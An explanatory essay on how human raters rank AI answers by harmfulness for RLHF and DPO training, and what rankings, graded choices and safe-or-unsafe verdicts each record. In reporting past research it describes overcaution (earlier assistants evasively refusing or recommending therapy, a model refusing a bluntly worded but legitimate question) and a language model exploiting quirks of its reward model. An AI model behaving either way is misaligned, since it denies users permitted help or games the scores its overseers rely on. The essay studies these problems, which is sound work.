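# Ranking AI answers by harmfulness: how human raters do it, and what rankings add to binary labels

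## How human judgements of harmful answers reach a model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their ability from learning to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. This training does not reward a model for refusing to help with a crime. Developers therefore train the model further, partly on data from raters, people whom a company pays or recruits to judge the model's answers. For safety, raters judge which answers are harmful, or which of several is the most harmful.

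The standard way to change a model using such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three stages. First, the developer trains the model on good example answers. Next, the model answers a range of prompts (what users write), raters compare the answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Commercial developers repeat this process many times, with new judgements and revised safety policies.

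### Why people do the judging

The method became well known through work on simulated robots and Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks whose goal a person can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, let alone write down, such as making a robot scramble an egg. Success is hard to express as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough formula often scores well without doing what people wanted. The researchers instead had contractors watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one, which took three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains.

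Harm in text is at least as hard to put into a formula. A list of banned words would catch insults but miss a polite, well-organised answer that helps with fraud. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected nearly 39,000 attempts to provoke models at the AI company Anthropic. The harmful answers ranged from offensive language to subtler, non-violent unethical content. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, expected human feedback to be most useful where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize".

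Harm is not always easy to recognise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model built with RLHF. Raters first marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because it took too much guessing about how someone would use the text. For example, a toxic passage does damage in a chatbot but might be useful to an engineer building a toxicity detector. The researchers switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains violent content or denigrates a protected group.

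Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Position*, arguing that raters often have no settled preference on value-laden questions, including those about harmfulness, and form one on the spot. They accept that people probably do have stable preferences between clearly better and clearly worse answers. But if they are right about the harder cases, RLHF treats some improvised judgements as if they were lasting human values.

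### One judgement from start to finish

Anthropic's 2022 data collection is a well-documented case in which raters judged harm specifically. It began with people writing prompts meant to get bad answers, which developers call red teaming. They need it because ordinary use supplies too few examples. In the traffic that Ouyang's team sampled from OpenAI's customers, most harm categories came up too rarely to show a statistically significant difference between models.

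Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk, and asked them to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and make it behave badly. Each rater wrote a short plan of attack before starting and kept to one topic. The instructions told raters to rely on creativity and avoid obvious profanity, warned them of sensitive content, and asked them to choose topics they could tolerate. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attempts.

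After each message from the rater, the assistant produced two answers, which differed because a language model generates words partly at random. The rater picked the more harmful answer and the conversation continued, typically for one to four turns. Showing two answers gave the rater two chances per turn to get a harmful one, and it also produced a pair of answers ranked by harmfulness.

In an invented example, a rater plays a sacked employee who wants to get back at a former manager. One answer outlines a campaign of harassment, while the other declines and suggests a formal complaint. The rater clicks on the first answer as the more harmful one. The dataset now holds the conversation so far, the two answers and a mark showing which was worse. Many datasets label the better answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", regardless of which one the rater clicked.

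Anthropic did not define "harmful" for its raters. The researchers considered harm complex and subjective and let each rater decide what counted. Other projects write rules. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), raters checked every answer against 14 categories of harm, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The raters then ranked the two answers in each pair. The standard for ranking answers by safety is called harmlessness. Its meaning depends on the project's instructions, or on the rater's own understanding of the word where the instructions don't define it.

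A single click has very little effect, because the reward model learns from many comparisons together. Anthropic's first batch contained about 42,000 from red teaming. A reward model is usually a language model that the developer has altered to output a number instead of text. During training it processes both answers in a pair, and the training procedure adjusts it until the better answer tends to get the higher number. Afterwards it can score any single answer, including one that no rater has read. In Anthropic's version, a low score means a more harmful answer, and the gap between two scores corresponds to the probability that raters would prefer one answer to the other.

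The reward model is needed because reinforcement learning works by trial and error over a huge number of attempts, and people are too slow to judge them all. Christiano and colleagues thought that having a human do so would be prohibitively expensive, and their raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. For the final stage, Bai and colleagues used about 137,000 prompts from their human conversations and another 369,000 written by a language model.

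In that final stage, which involves no raters, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model's behaviour moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what raters judged.

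A reward model's scores can become unreliable if a language model is trained against it for too long. To test this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained language models against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two sets of scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit quirks of the reward model it was trained against. To address this, they collected new comparisons on their latest models roughly every week and retrained. The new comparisons covered only helpfulness, so they don't show how well this remedy works for harm.

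The procedure made models harder to provoke into giving harmful answers. Ganguli and colleagues tested models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger RLHF models resisted attack better than smaller ones, while plain language models showed no such trend. The most resistant system at every size skipped the last stage. It generated 16 answers, ranked them with the reward model and kept the two least harmful. It tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers.

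*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable in training than RLHF, although it depends on the same kind of preference data.

Much of this detail is several years old because newer documents contain little about who the raters are or what they see. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found most of the information on human feedback in papers from 2022 and 2023. Developers also increasingly use data that models generate, including judgements by models in place of raters. People still do some of the work. Anthropic's *System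 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the work the company buys from data platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, though only some of those will have been judgements of harm.

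### Why helpfulness and harmlessness data stay apart

Developers also want useful answers, and on a dangerous prompt the useful answer is often not the safe one. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a request for guidance on serious violence. The more helpful answer complies in an orderly, complete way, and the more harmless one refuses and mentions the legal risks. A rater who has to name the "better" answer must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and the recorded choice doesn't show how they did it. Ouyang's team faced the same conflict and told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished model.

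Most safety-focused projects have avoided the problem by asking about helpfulness and harmfulness separately. Anthropic ran two collections, one in which raters sought help and picked the more helpful answer, and the red-teaming one. Meta also ran separate collections for its Llama 2 models, which let it give raters specific guidelines for each, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Dai and colleagues had raters rank the same pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

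The case for collecting the data separately seems strong, because Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other.

(Correction: I garbled the opening of that last sentence. It should read: "The numbers support separate collection as well:".)

Anthropic collected its two datasets separately but trained one reward model on both, which worked, and worked better as the models grew. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. On pairs from Meta's safety data, the safety model matched the rater's choice only slightly more often than the helpfulness model did (64.5% against 62.8%). The gap was wider on helpfulness pairs, where the safety model matched 56.2% of choices and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Each model's training mix included some of the other's data, so these figures probably understate how much the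 two standards differ.

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, in which a higher score means a more harmful answer. They then trained the language model to maximize reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. The weight on harm rises automatically whenever the average cost exceeds that limit. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset paper, reports that training on separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness gave better results on both.

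Even when the data are kept apart, developers must decide whether raters should pick the better or the worse answer. Some of Anthropic's earlier models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which Bai and colleagues traced partly to the red-teaming task. A flat refusal is enough to score well on harmlessness, and because raters always picked the worse answer, the conversations became more harmful and held few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues advised others to have raters pick the better answer. In early trials, however, raters who were trying to provoke harmful answers found it confusing to then select the least harmful one, and they made mistakes.

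### What the record leaves out

Anthropic's raters could say how strongly they preferred one answer. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and stored the rest without their strength, so the data doesn't show which preferences were narrow and which were obvious. Meta kept the strength of each preference, on a four-point scale, and for safety data also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 35% of its safety pairs both answers were unsafe, so the chosen answer was only the less bad of the two. In another 47% both were safe. A safe-or-unsafe label alone would therefore not have distinguished the two answers in 82% of the pairs.

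Recording more detail about each judgement takes time that raters could spend on other things. Meta asked raters to choose between two answers mainly so that it could cover a wider variety of prompts. Ganguli and colleagues showed two answers to keep the interface simple, though their method extends to any number. But Ouyang's team had raters rank between four and nine answers per prompt to gather comparisons faster, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. So it is not obvious which format takes more of a rater's time. What information is lost when a judgement of harm is stored as a binary label, and how much more work would it take to keep it?

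## Verdicts, choices, graded choices and rankings

Researchers use "binary" for two different kinds of label. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) use "binary signal" for a mark on one answer, desirable or undesirable. Meta's *Llama 2* uses "binary comparison" for a choice of the better of two answers. Raters judge an answer against a standard when they mark it, but only against one other answer when they compare. A developer who stores harm judgements as binary labels loses different information depending on which kind they use.

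### The four forms

A verdict classifies a single answer as safe or unsafe. The rater needs the prompt, the answer and a rule for telling safe answers from unsafe ones.

A choice records which of two answers to the same prompt the rater preferred. When the standard is harmlessness, the preferred answer is the less harmful one. The rater doesn't have to decide whether either answer is acceptable.

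In a graded choice, the rater also says how much better the chosen answer is, using a short list of grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". The grades have an order but no fixed size, so a developer can't assume that one "much better" equals three "slightly better" grades.

A ranking orders three or more answers to one prompt, with or without ties. A ranking of two answers would be a choice, and a longer ranking breaks down into one choice for every pair, so a ranking of four answers gives six choices.

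Choices cannot always be turned back into a ranking. Ignoring ties, a rater who judged the six pairs one at a time could produce 64 sets of choices, and only 24 fit a ranking. The other 40 contain a loop, in which the rater finds one answer less harmful than a second, the second less harmful than a third, and the third less harmful than the first. A ranking task makes loops impossible, which keeps the data consistent but hides the cases in which the rater had no consistent order to give.

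### Four answers to one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour's dog that barks all night. The model produces four answers:

- a bare refusal;
- a guided refusal, which declines but explains how to raise the noise with the neighbour or the local council;
- a vague harmful answer, which agrees to help but says only that some household products would work;
- a detailed harmful answer, which names a substance, a dose and a way to avoid suspicion.

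| Form | What a rater might record | What a developer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on all four | Both refusals safe, both harmful answers unsafe | Which harmful answer is worse, and which refusal is better |
| One choice | The vague answer is less harmful than the detailed one | Whether either is acceptable, and anything about the refusals |
| One graded choice | The vague answer is much less harmful than the detailed one | The same, although the size of the gap is now roughly known |
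| A ranking | Guided refusal, bare refusal, vague answer, detailed answer | Where the safe answers stop, and how large each gap is |

A rater can give four answers 16 different sets of harmful-or-not verdicts (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). The rater can rank them in 24 ways without ties (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or 75 with ties allowed. Ranking has more possible outcomes, but a ranking doesn't show which answers the rater would call harmful.

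The verdicts in the table are consistent with four strict orderings, because the two refusals could go in either order and so could the two harmful answers. If all four answers had been unsafe, the verdicts would have been consistent with all 24 orderings and given a developer no basis for choosing between the answers.

Conversely, an ordering doesn't show which answers are unsafe. A rater could also rank four answers to a harmless question about dog training from best to worst, and the stored ranking would look just like the one for the poisoning request. To recover the verdicts, a developer needs to know where the rater would draw a line between safe and unsafe. The line can fall in five places: above all four answers, below all four, or in one of the three gaps between them. There are therefore 24 × 5 = 120 possible orderings with a line. This count assumes that every safe answer ranks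 above every unsafe one. Without that rule, any of the 16 verdict patterns could accompany any of the 24 orderings, giving 24 × 16 = 384 combinations.

Voting theorists call a ranking with a line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates a "preference-approval". In this model, which Brams and Sanver introduced in 2009, each voter ranks the candidates and sets the lowest position they would accept. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) builds on the model and assumes that every voter accepts at least one candidate, which for four candidates leaves four places for the line and 96 possible records. Judging harm requires a fifth place, above all the answers, because sometimes every answer is unsafe, as in about a third of Meta's safety pairs.

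Developers can go wrong when they treat a choice as a verdict. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) wanted pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, so they had GPT-4o-mini label the answers in two public datasets. It labeled 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe in PKU-SafeRLHF, which had 43,452 pairs, and 87.2% of the rejected answers safe in 49,388 single-turn pairs from Anthropic's data.

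Kumar and colleagues call the PKU-SafeRLHF labels "effectively inverted", which seems too strong. A rater who picks the less harmful of two harmful answers has done the task correctly. The error occurs when someone later takes "chosen" to mean "safe". Kumar and colleagues explain the Anthropic figure differently, saying that "rejected" often meant less helpful in that dataset. Both percentages depend on one model judge and its policy, so they are best read as rough estimates.

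Some training methods incorporate this reading. To compare their method with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each choice into two examples, marking the chosen answer as desirable and the rejected one as undesirable. For the two harmful answers about the dog, this split would mark the vague one as desirable.

### What early projects collected and what they kept

Raters in Anthropic's 2022 project gave graded choices, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight" in the training data. A firm judgement that a detailed harmful answer was worse than a refusal therefore counted the same as a mild preference between two refusals.

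Dropping the weakest preferences was defensible, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time and near-ties were probably the least reliable. But that doesn't justify discarding information about how strong the other preferences were.

The first batch had about equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness, so nearly all the rater data on harm used to train the reward model came from conversations with one early model.

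OpenAI collected more about each answer for InstructGPT. In the interface that Ouyang and colleagues built, a rater first scored each answer separately from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. Several of these questions concerned harm, including whether the answer gave harmful advice or encouraged violence or self-harm. The rater then ranked all the answers. The researchers encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

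The researchers trained the reward model on orderings from about 33,000 prompts, which they split into pairs, dropping the ties. Pairs from the same ranking were highly correlated, so the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine answers give less information than 36 separate judgements. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted (learned the particular examples rather than the general pattern) after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

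These rankings were of overall quality, and during training the raters put helpfulness first, so the InstructGPT data doesn't show how people order answers by harm. A separate evaluation in the project came closer. Models continued sentences that were sometimes rude or violent, and raters scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 2, with 1 for text that only some people would find toxic. They then ranked the continuations by how respectful, plausible and non-toxic they were. If all the continuations were plausible, raters were to order them by toxicity.

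Meta recorded the most detail about pairs. A rater wrote a prompt, received answers from two variants of the model and had to pick one, then marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The safety labels add a line between safe and unsafe answers, so each safety pair is the smallest possible ranking with such a line. Either both answers are safe, neither is, or only the preferred one is. Meta also used the strength of each preference in training, by requiring a wider gap between the reward model's scores when the preference was stronger.

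Meta's researchers left out every pair in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed people would also prefer the safer answer. The raters may have made mistakes in those pairs, but they may also have put something else ahead of safety or disagreed with the guidelines about what was unsafe. Readers can't tell which from the published data.

*BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) dealt with the same conflict while the raters were still working. In the first stage, raters gave each answer a verdict, using 14 categories of harm as Dai's team did. In the second, raters saw several answers to one prompt, with the verdicts attached, and ranked them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The rules required every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one on harmlessness. A rater who thought a verdict was wrong could flag it and rank the answers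 according to their own view, and the research team would then re-examine the affected comparisons.

In the smaller of the two datasets that Ji and colleagues released, about three quarters of the prompts had three answers and a fifth had six. About 57% of the answers were unsafe, so raters often had to rank several unsafe answers that had the same verdict. This design records everything in the 120-way count, but it requires judging each answer twice.

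### When the conversation follows the worse answer

Having raters click the worse answer instead of the better one changes what they see next, though the stored choice is the same. In Anthropic's red teaming, raters always clicked the more harmful answer, and the conversation continued from it.

If the rater in the dog example picks the detailed answer and asks a follow-up question, the model replies in a conversation where it has already helped. Its next two answers are likely to be worse than they would be after a refusal. Over several turns, the data comes to include many comparisons between bad answers and few between a guided refusal and a bare refusal.

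Bai and colleagues wanted their models to refuse harmful requests, explain why they were harmful, and perhaps try to talk the person out of them. They informally called such a model a "hostage negotiator". But the models had little data to learn this from beyond the first turn of a conversation.

The effect showed up in the reward model's scores during reinforcement learning. The language model's harmlessness scores rose to the top end of the range found in the raters' comparisons, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside the range. Bai and colleagues took this to mean that training had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, which fits the models' tendency to recommend therapy to anyone who sounded unhappy.

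More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because a model quickly learns to refuse flatly, and after that there is nothing more to gain. The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the final stage of training.

The problem arose because a single click both recorded a preference and steered the conversation. An interface could separate the two, for example by asking which answer is better and then letting the rater continue from either one. Ranking several answers would suit such an interface, because the ranking would include the comparison between the two refusals even if the rater then continued from the worst answer.

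### Recent collections

Recent projects still tend to collect more detail than they use. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a general-purpose dataset with more than 6,400 raters, three to five people gave graded choices on each pair of responses. They could also answer "Neither response is valid", and the researchers removed every pair that received even one such answer. That is reasonable for learning what a good answer looks like, but a safety project that removed pairs marked "neither is safe" would lose its comparisons between unsafe answers.

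In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), raters placed prompts, rather than answers, on a four-step scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The researchers then merged the steps into a safe-or-harmful label for training, reasoning that raters who disagreed were usually only one step apart. But if the scale is cut in the middle, a one-step disagreement can still reverse the label, because the two middle steps fall on opposite sides of the cut.

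Automated pipelines discard even more. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for models that handle images as well as text, started with nine answers to each of 53,101 prompts. One reward model scored every answer for harmlessness and another scored it for helpfulness. The answer with the highest combined score became the "chosen" one, and the "rejected" one was drawn at random from the other eight. Nine scored answers form 36 pairs, but the dataset keeps only one, and its rejected answer could be almost as good as the chosen one.

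OpenAI has published a fuller record. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, with four answers to each. The prompts were more about contested values than dangerous requests, although some involved harm. One, quoted in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), came from an imagined manager who wanted a legal way to avoid hiring women. Raters first flagged any answer they found unacceptable, then ranked all four, with ties allowed, and explained their decisions in writing. They also rated specific criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10, which suggests why they preferred one answer to another.

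The flags in the released data add information that the rankings lack. On a question about whether people should stop eating beef, four raters gave the same ranking, but one of them flagged nothing, two flagged the lowest-ranked answer, and one flagged the lowest two. A fifth rater, with a different ranking, flagged all four answers. Unlike Ji and colleagues, OpenAI did not force the flags and the ranking to agree, and on a question about immigration one rater flagged an answer as unacceptable and then ranked it first. It is hard to know whether the rater meant to do this, but a stricter interface would not have allowed it.

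Raters in this project ranked each set of answers twice, once by their own preference and once by what would be best for the world. One rater's favourite answer to the beef question came last in their ranking for the world, and their third choice came first.

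## What makes one answer less harmful than another

Anthropic largely let each rater decide what counted as harm when ranking answers by harmlessness, though its researchers had a working definition. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) count an answer as harmful if it harms the user or helps the user pursue harmful aims.

Two datasets from Peking University come with much fuller rules. BeaverTails, released by Ji and colleagues in 2023, contains about 334,000 verdicts on answers to provocative questions and 362,000 comparisons for harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF followed in 2024, with verdicts on 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, about 167,000 comparisons and a scale of severity. The paper describing it appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025.

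Under both sets of rules, an answer is harmless if the question and answer together create no risk in any category on a fixed list of harms. The less harmful of two answers is usually the one that removes more of the risk in the question and adds less new risk.

### What harmlessness leaves out

Helpfulness is the easiest quality to separate from harmlessness. Ji and colleagues told raters to judge helpfulness by whether an answer gets the job done, regardless of whether the job is legal or moral. Rankings by helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict on dangerous prompts, but not always, so a developer can't get one by reversing the other. For a request in *PKU-SafeRLHF* about bribing an official without leaving evidence, the answer that recommended a lawyer ranked first on both.

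Politeness is a poor guide to harmfulness too, although insults and obscenities count as harms. In a test for *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Google's toxicity-scoring service, Perspective, caught 11% of the unsafe pairs, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 5%. Neither aims to cover every harm in the dataset. In an earlier test with 140 provocative prompts, Ji and colleagues found that Perspective gave low scores to answers about terrorism and animal abuse that human raters, GPT-4 and the team's own moderation model all classified as harmful. It also flagged acceptable replies to sexual prompts, apparently because they contained explicit words.

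Factual accuracy matters only where a mistake could hurt someone. Ji and colleagues told raters to ignore honesty except on law, morality and personal safety. When a user asked what happened on January 6th, one model described an election in Ukraine. Under the guidelines, this answer is safe because the error involves none of those subjects. An answer saying that 4,000 milligrams of salt is fine if the user controls other sources is classed as unsafe. That classification is doubtful, since 4,000 milligrams is four grams and the World Health Organization's recommended limit for adults is five grams a day. The researchers may have been thinking of sodium. Raters sometimes need to get the facts right before they can judge the harm.

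### Judging the question and answer as a pair

The harmfulness of the prompt is harder to set aside, because it affects what a good answer has to do. Ji and colleagues deal with it through "risk neutralization", in which the rater reads the question and answer together and considers whether the answer removes the risk that the question raised. Suppose a user states an antisemitic conspiracy theory as fact. The pair is unsafe if the reply agrees with the claim or lets it pass, but safe if the reply rebuts it, even though the user's words are still offensive.

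The term is a little too strong, because a rater can tell whether the answer adds to the danger but not whether the person who asked has given up the idea.

A filter that looks only at prompts would reject the conspiracy theory before the model could rebut it. OpenAI had a related problem with models trained to decide whether to refuse a prompt. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded version in full and refused the blunter one, though both asked for the same information. The paper's alternative, safe-completion training, scores the answer for safety instead of treating the prompt as one to answer or refuse. But if a user clearly states an intention to do harm, OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal, even when the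 information is general enough to give to anyone else.

### The ordering rules

Several of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails concern crime: violence, theft and fraud, drugs and weapons, terrorism, and child abuse. Others cover hate speech, discrimination, privacy, sexual content, self-harm, animal abuse and non-violent unethical behaviour. The last two are misinformation about ethics, law and safety, and controversial topics, including politics.

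*PKU-SafeRLHF* has 19 categories. New ones include national security, public health, copyright, cybercrime, human trafficking, mental manipulation and environmental damage. Politics, misinformation, self-harm and child abuse no longer have separate categories, so raters have to place answers involving them under broader ones such as psychological or physical harm.

The categories help raters decide whether an answer is safe but are less useful for ranking answers. Ji and colleagues found that an answer flagged in several categories was not necessarily more harmful than an answer flagged in one. They told raters to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one and gave them three further rules. First, a refusal that offers advice, facts or legal and moral guidance ranks above a bare refusal. Second, between answers of similar safety, the better one has more objective evidence, a more neutral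 and balanced position, less legal risk and clearer wording. Third, ties should be very rare; raters may record one only if the answers are completely equal, and must then add a note or mark the judgement as very uncertain.

Together these rules give the ranking shown earlier for the four answers about the neighbour's dog. But the rule favouring clear wording makes sense only for the two refusals, because clear instructions for poisoning an animal are more dangerous than vague ones.

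### Three levels of severity

*PKU-SafeRLHF* assigns each unsafe answer a severity level based on how large the impact would be and what response it would require. The researchers drew on film and video game ratings, American emergency management and Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of powerful models. The examples below come from their guidance on privacy.

| Level | Impact | Response needed | Example |
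|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a limited social effect, without breaking the law | Simple personal measures | Accidentally revealing a friend's contact details |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death, but usually no severe long-term consequences | Government or professional help | Disclosing people's health or financial records without permission |
| Severe | Extremely serious harm to groups, such as mass casualties or major economic loss | National or international resources | A breach that exposes millions of people's records |

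People seem to use similar tests without any training. In *Beyond Harassment* (2026), people with disabilities rated the severity of harms they had experienced in social virtual reality. They tended to rate a harm as more severe when they said it was hard to get over or that they had turned to a therapist or close friends, and as less severe when it passed quickly and they could handle it alone. But they also gave high ratings to harms closely tied to their identity as disabled people, and neither test in the table covers identity.

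The levels are sometimes hard to apply. In one example, a user asks how to punish a schoolmate by force, and an answer suggests luring him somewhere secluded and beating him with a weapon. The guidelines call this minor harm because the injuries are unlikely to threaten his life. But minor harm is also supposed to be legal and to require no outside help, and this assault fails both conditions.

### Hard cases

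Two unsafe answers can have the same severity level even when one is more harmful. *PKU-SafeRLHF* requires raters to rank such answers unless their content is very similar. In one example, both answers to a request about breaking into a government database were rated severe, but the one that explained the attack and how intruders avoid detection more fully was ranked as more harmful. This seems right, since three severity levels are too coarse to capture how much practical help an answer gives. However, raters must also choose when they see no real difference, so the data mixes guesses with firm judgements.

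Oddly, the levels can rate a lesser harm to many people as worse than a grave harm to one. Only harm to groups can be severe, so an answer that helps someone commit a single murder counts as moderate, as does one that gets a business sued over unlicensed software. A leak of millions of personal records is severe. A small nuisance to millions fits no level well, because it is too widespread to be minor and too slight to be severe. Ranking reduces the problem, because raters compare answers to the same prompt and seldom have to weigh a murder against a data breach.

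Neither test mentions probability, which makes it hard to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one. Under the guidelines for *PKU-SafeRLHF*, raters should consider what might follow from an answer but avoid "excessive extrapolation". Yuan and colleagues had a language model grade harm on a four-level scale that combines severity with likelihood. On this scale, harm is negligible if the worst outcome is mild, however likely it is, and high if the worst outcome is grave, so an unlikely large harm normally ranks as worse than a likely small one. But their summary of the scale also classes any extremely unlikely harm as negligible, so an answer with a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe fits both the top and bottom levels.

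In principle, raters could resolve the conflict by multiplying severity by probability. A 50% chance of a harm of size 1 comes to 0.5, while a 1% chance of a harm of size 1,000 comes to 10. In practice, they know neither the severity nor the probability, and the result depends heavily on their guess about the rarer harm.

On contested political topics, Ji and colleagues told raters to treat an answer as safe if it neutrally presents both sides and unsafe if it gives a strong opinion. They made exceptions for questions they considered morally settled, such as whether Hitler was a bad person. Which questions count as settled is a judgment that varies between countries. The same guidelines group encouraging users to join demonstrations with violent crimes and incitement, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* gives organised but unauthorised medium-sized protests as an example of moderate harm. Raters elsewhere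 might regard advice on joining a peaceful protest as ordinary civic information.

A true statistic can count as harmful. The BeaverTails guidelines call for caution with data such as which racial group has the highest unemployment rate, even when the data is correct, because a model should not spread stereotypes. This is consistent with judging answers by risk instead of accuracy, and a bare figure can feed prejudice. But a student or policy analyst has a good reason to want the figure, and withholding it could suggest that somebody is hiding something. An answer that gives the figure and explains its causes should rank first. The guidelines do not make clear whether the bare figure or a refusal should come second.

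### The evasiveness problem

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They concluded that the model had learned to be evasive because their raters rewarded evasion, and suspected that having raters pick the worse answer had contributed.

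For later tests, the researchers newly instructed raters to choose an answer that explained its objection over one that evaded the question if the two were equally harmless. Raters then compared models at different points in their training. The harmlessness rating of a model trained on the earlier human judgements fell towards the end of training. On a separate measure, which scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, the same type of model kept getting less harmful. The researchers attributed the fall in the harmlessness rating to the model becoming more evasive, which the new instruction penalised. That is plausible, but the two measures used different raters, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

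Developers disagree about why a constructive refusal is better than a bare one. Anthropic's researchers considered evasive replies completely harmless but objected to them as unhelpful and opaque. Ji and colleagues consider the constructive refusal safer, because guidance removes more of the risk. Their view fits a prompt that mentions suicide, since a flat refusal may leave the person in more danger than a reply that points to help. It fits less well when someone wants a credit card number, because a warning about fraud does little for them.

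Yuan and colleagues count guidance as helpfulness. During training, each answer receives a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. If a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.1. A refusal that suggests a lawful alternative might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. A seriously harmful answer scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however useful it is.

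The researchers tested the method by comparing two models' answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. The models differed only in their safety training, with one trained using the new method and the other trained to refuse. Outside reviewers judged 90% of the first model's answers safe and 87% of the second's. They found the first model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the second's in 30%. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so the result does not depend on the company's definition of harm.

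When Anthropic trained models for too long with its constitutional method, which replaces raters' judgements of harm with a model's, some became overly harsh or told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Raters who follow the BeaverTails preference for more advice and moral guidance could easily encourage the same habits.

### Can one order cover every kind of harm?

Ranking answers in a single order of harmlessness assumes that raters can compare any two harms, however different. *DISARM* (2022), a paper on harmful memes, summarises an earlier study of 52 people that sorted online harm into physical, emotional, relational and financial kinds. It isn't obvious that raters can compare a broken friendship with lost money on the same scale.

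Ranking different harms in a single order is useful in practice because developers have to set priorities anyway. A model can give only one answer, and a company with limited time must decide which failures to fix first. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, point out that research and content moderation already involve implicit priorities among harms. An explicit order at least lets other people see and criticise those priorities. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) applies the idea broadly, using a language model to judge which of two social media texts is more harmful across six kinds of harm, from clickbait to self-injury.

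Philosophers who think some things are incomparable have a test for telling incomparability from a tie. Suppose a user wants revenge on a former partner. One answer helps expose the partner's secrets, another helps cheat them out of money, and a rater can't say which is worse. If the two answers are equally harmful, slightly increasing the sum should make the fraud worse than the exposure. If the rater still can't choose, the answers were apparently not tied, and perhaps no common measure exists. BeaverTails has no label for this situation. The rater must choose an order and can only mark it as uncertain, so hard comparisons and impossible ones look the same in the data.

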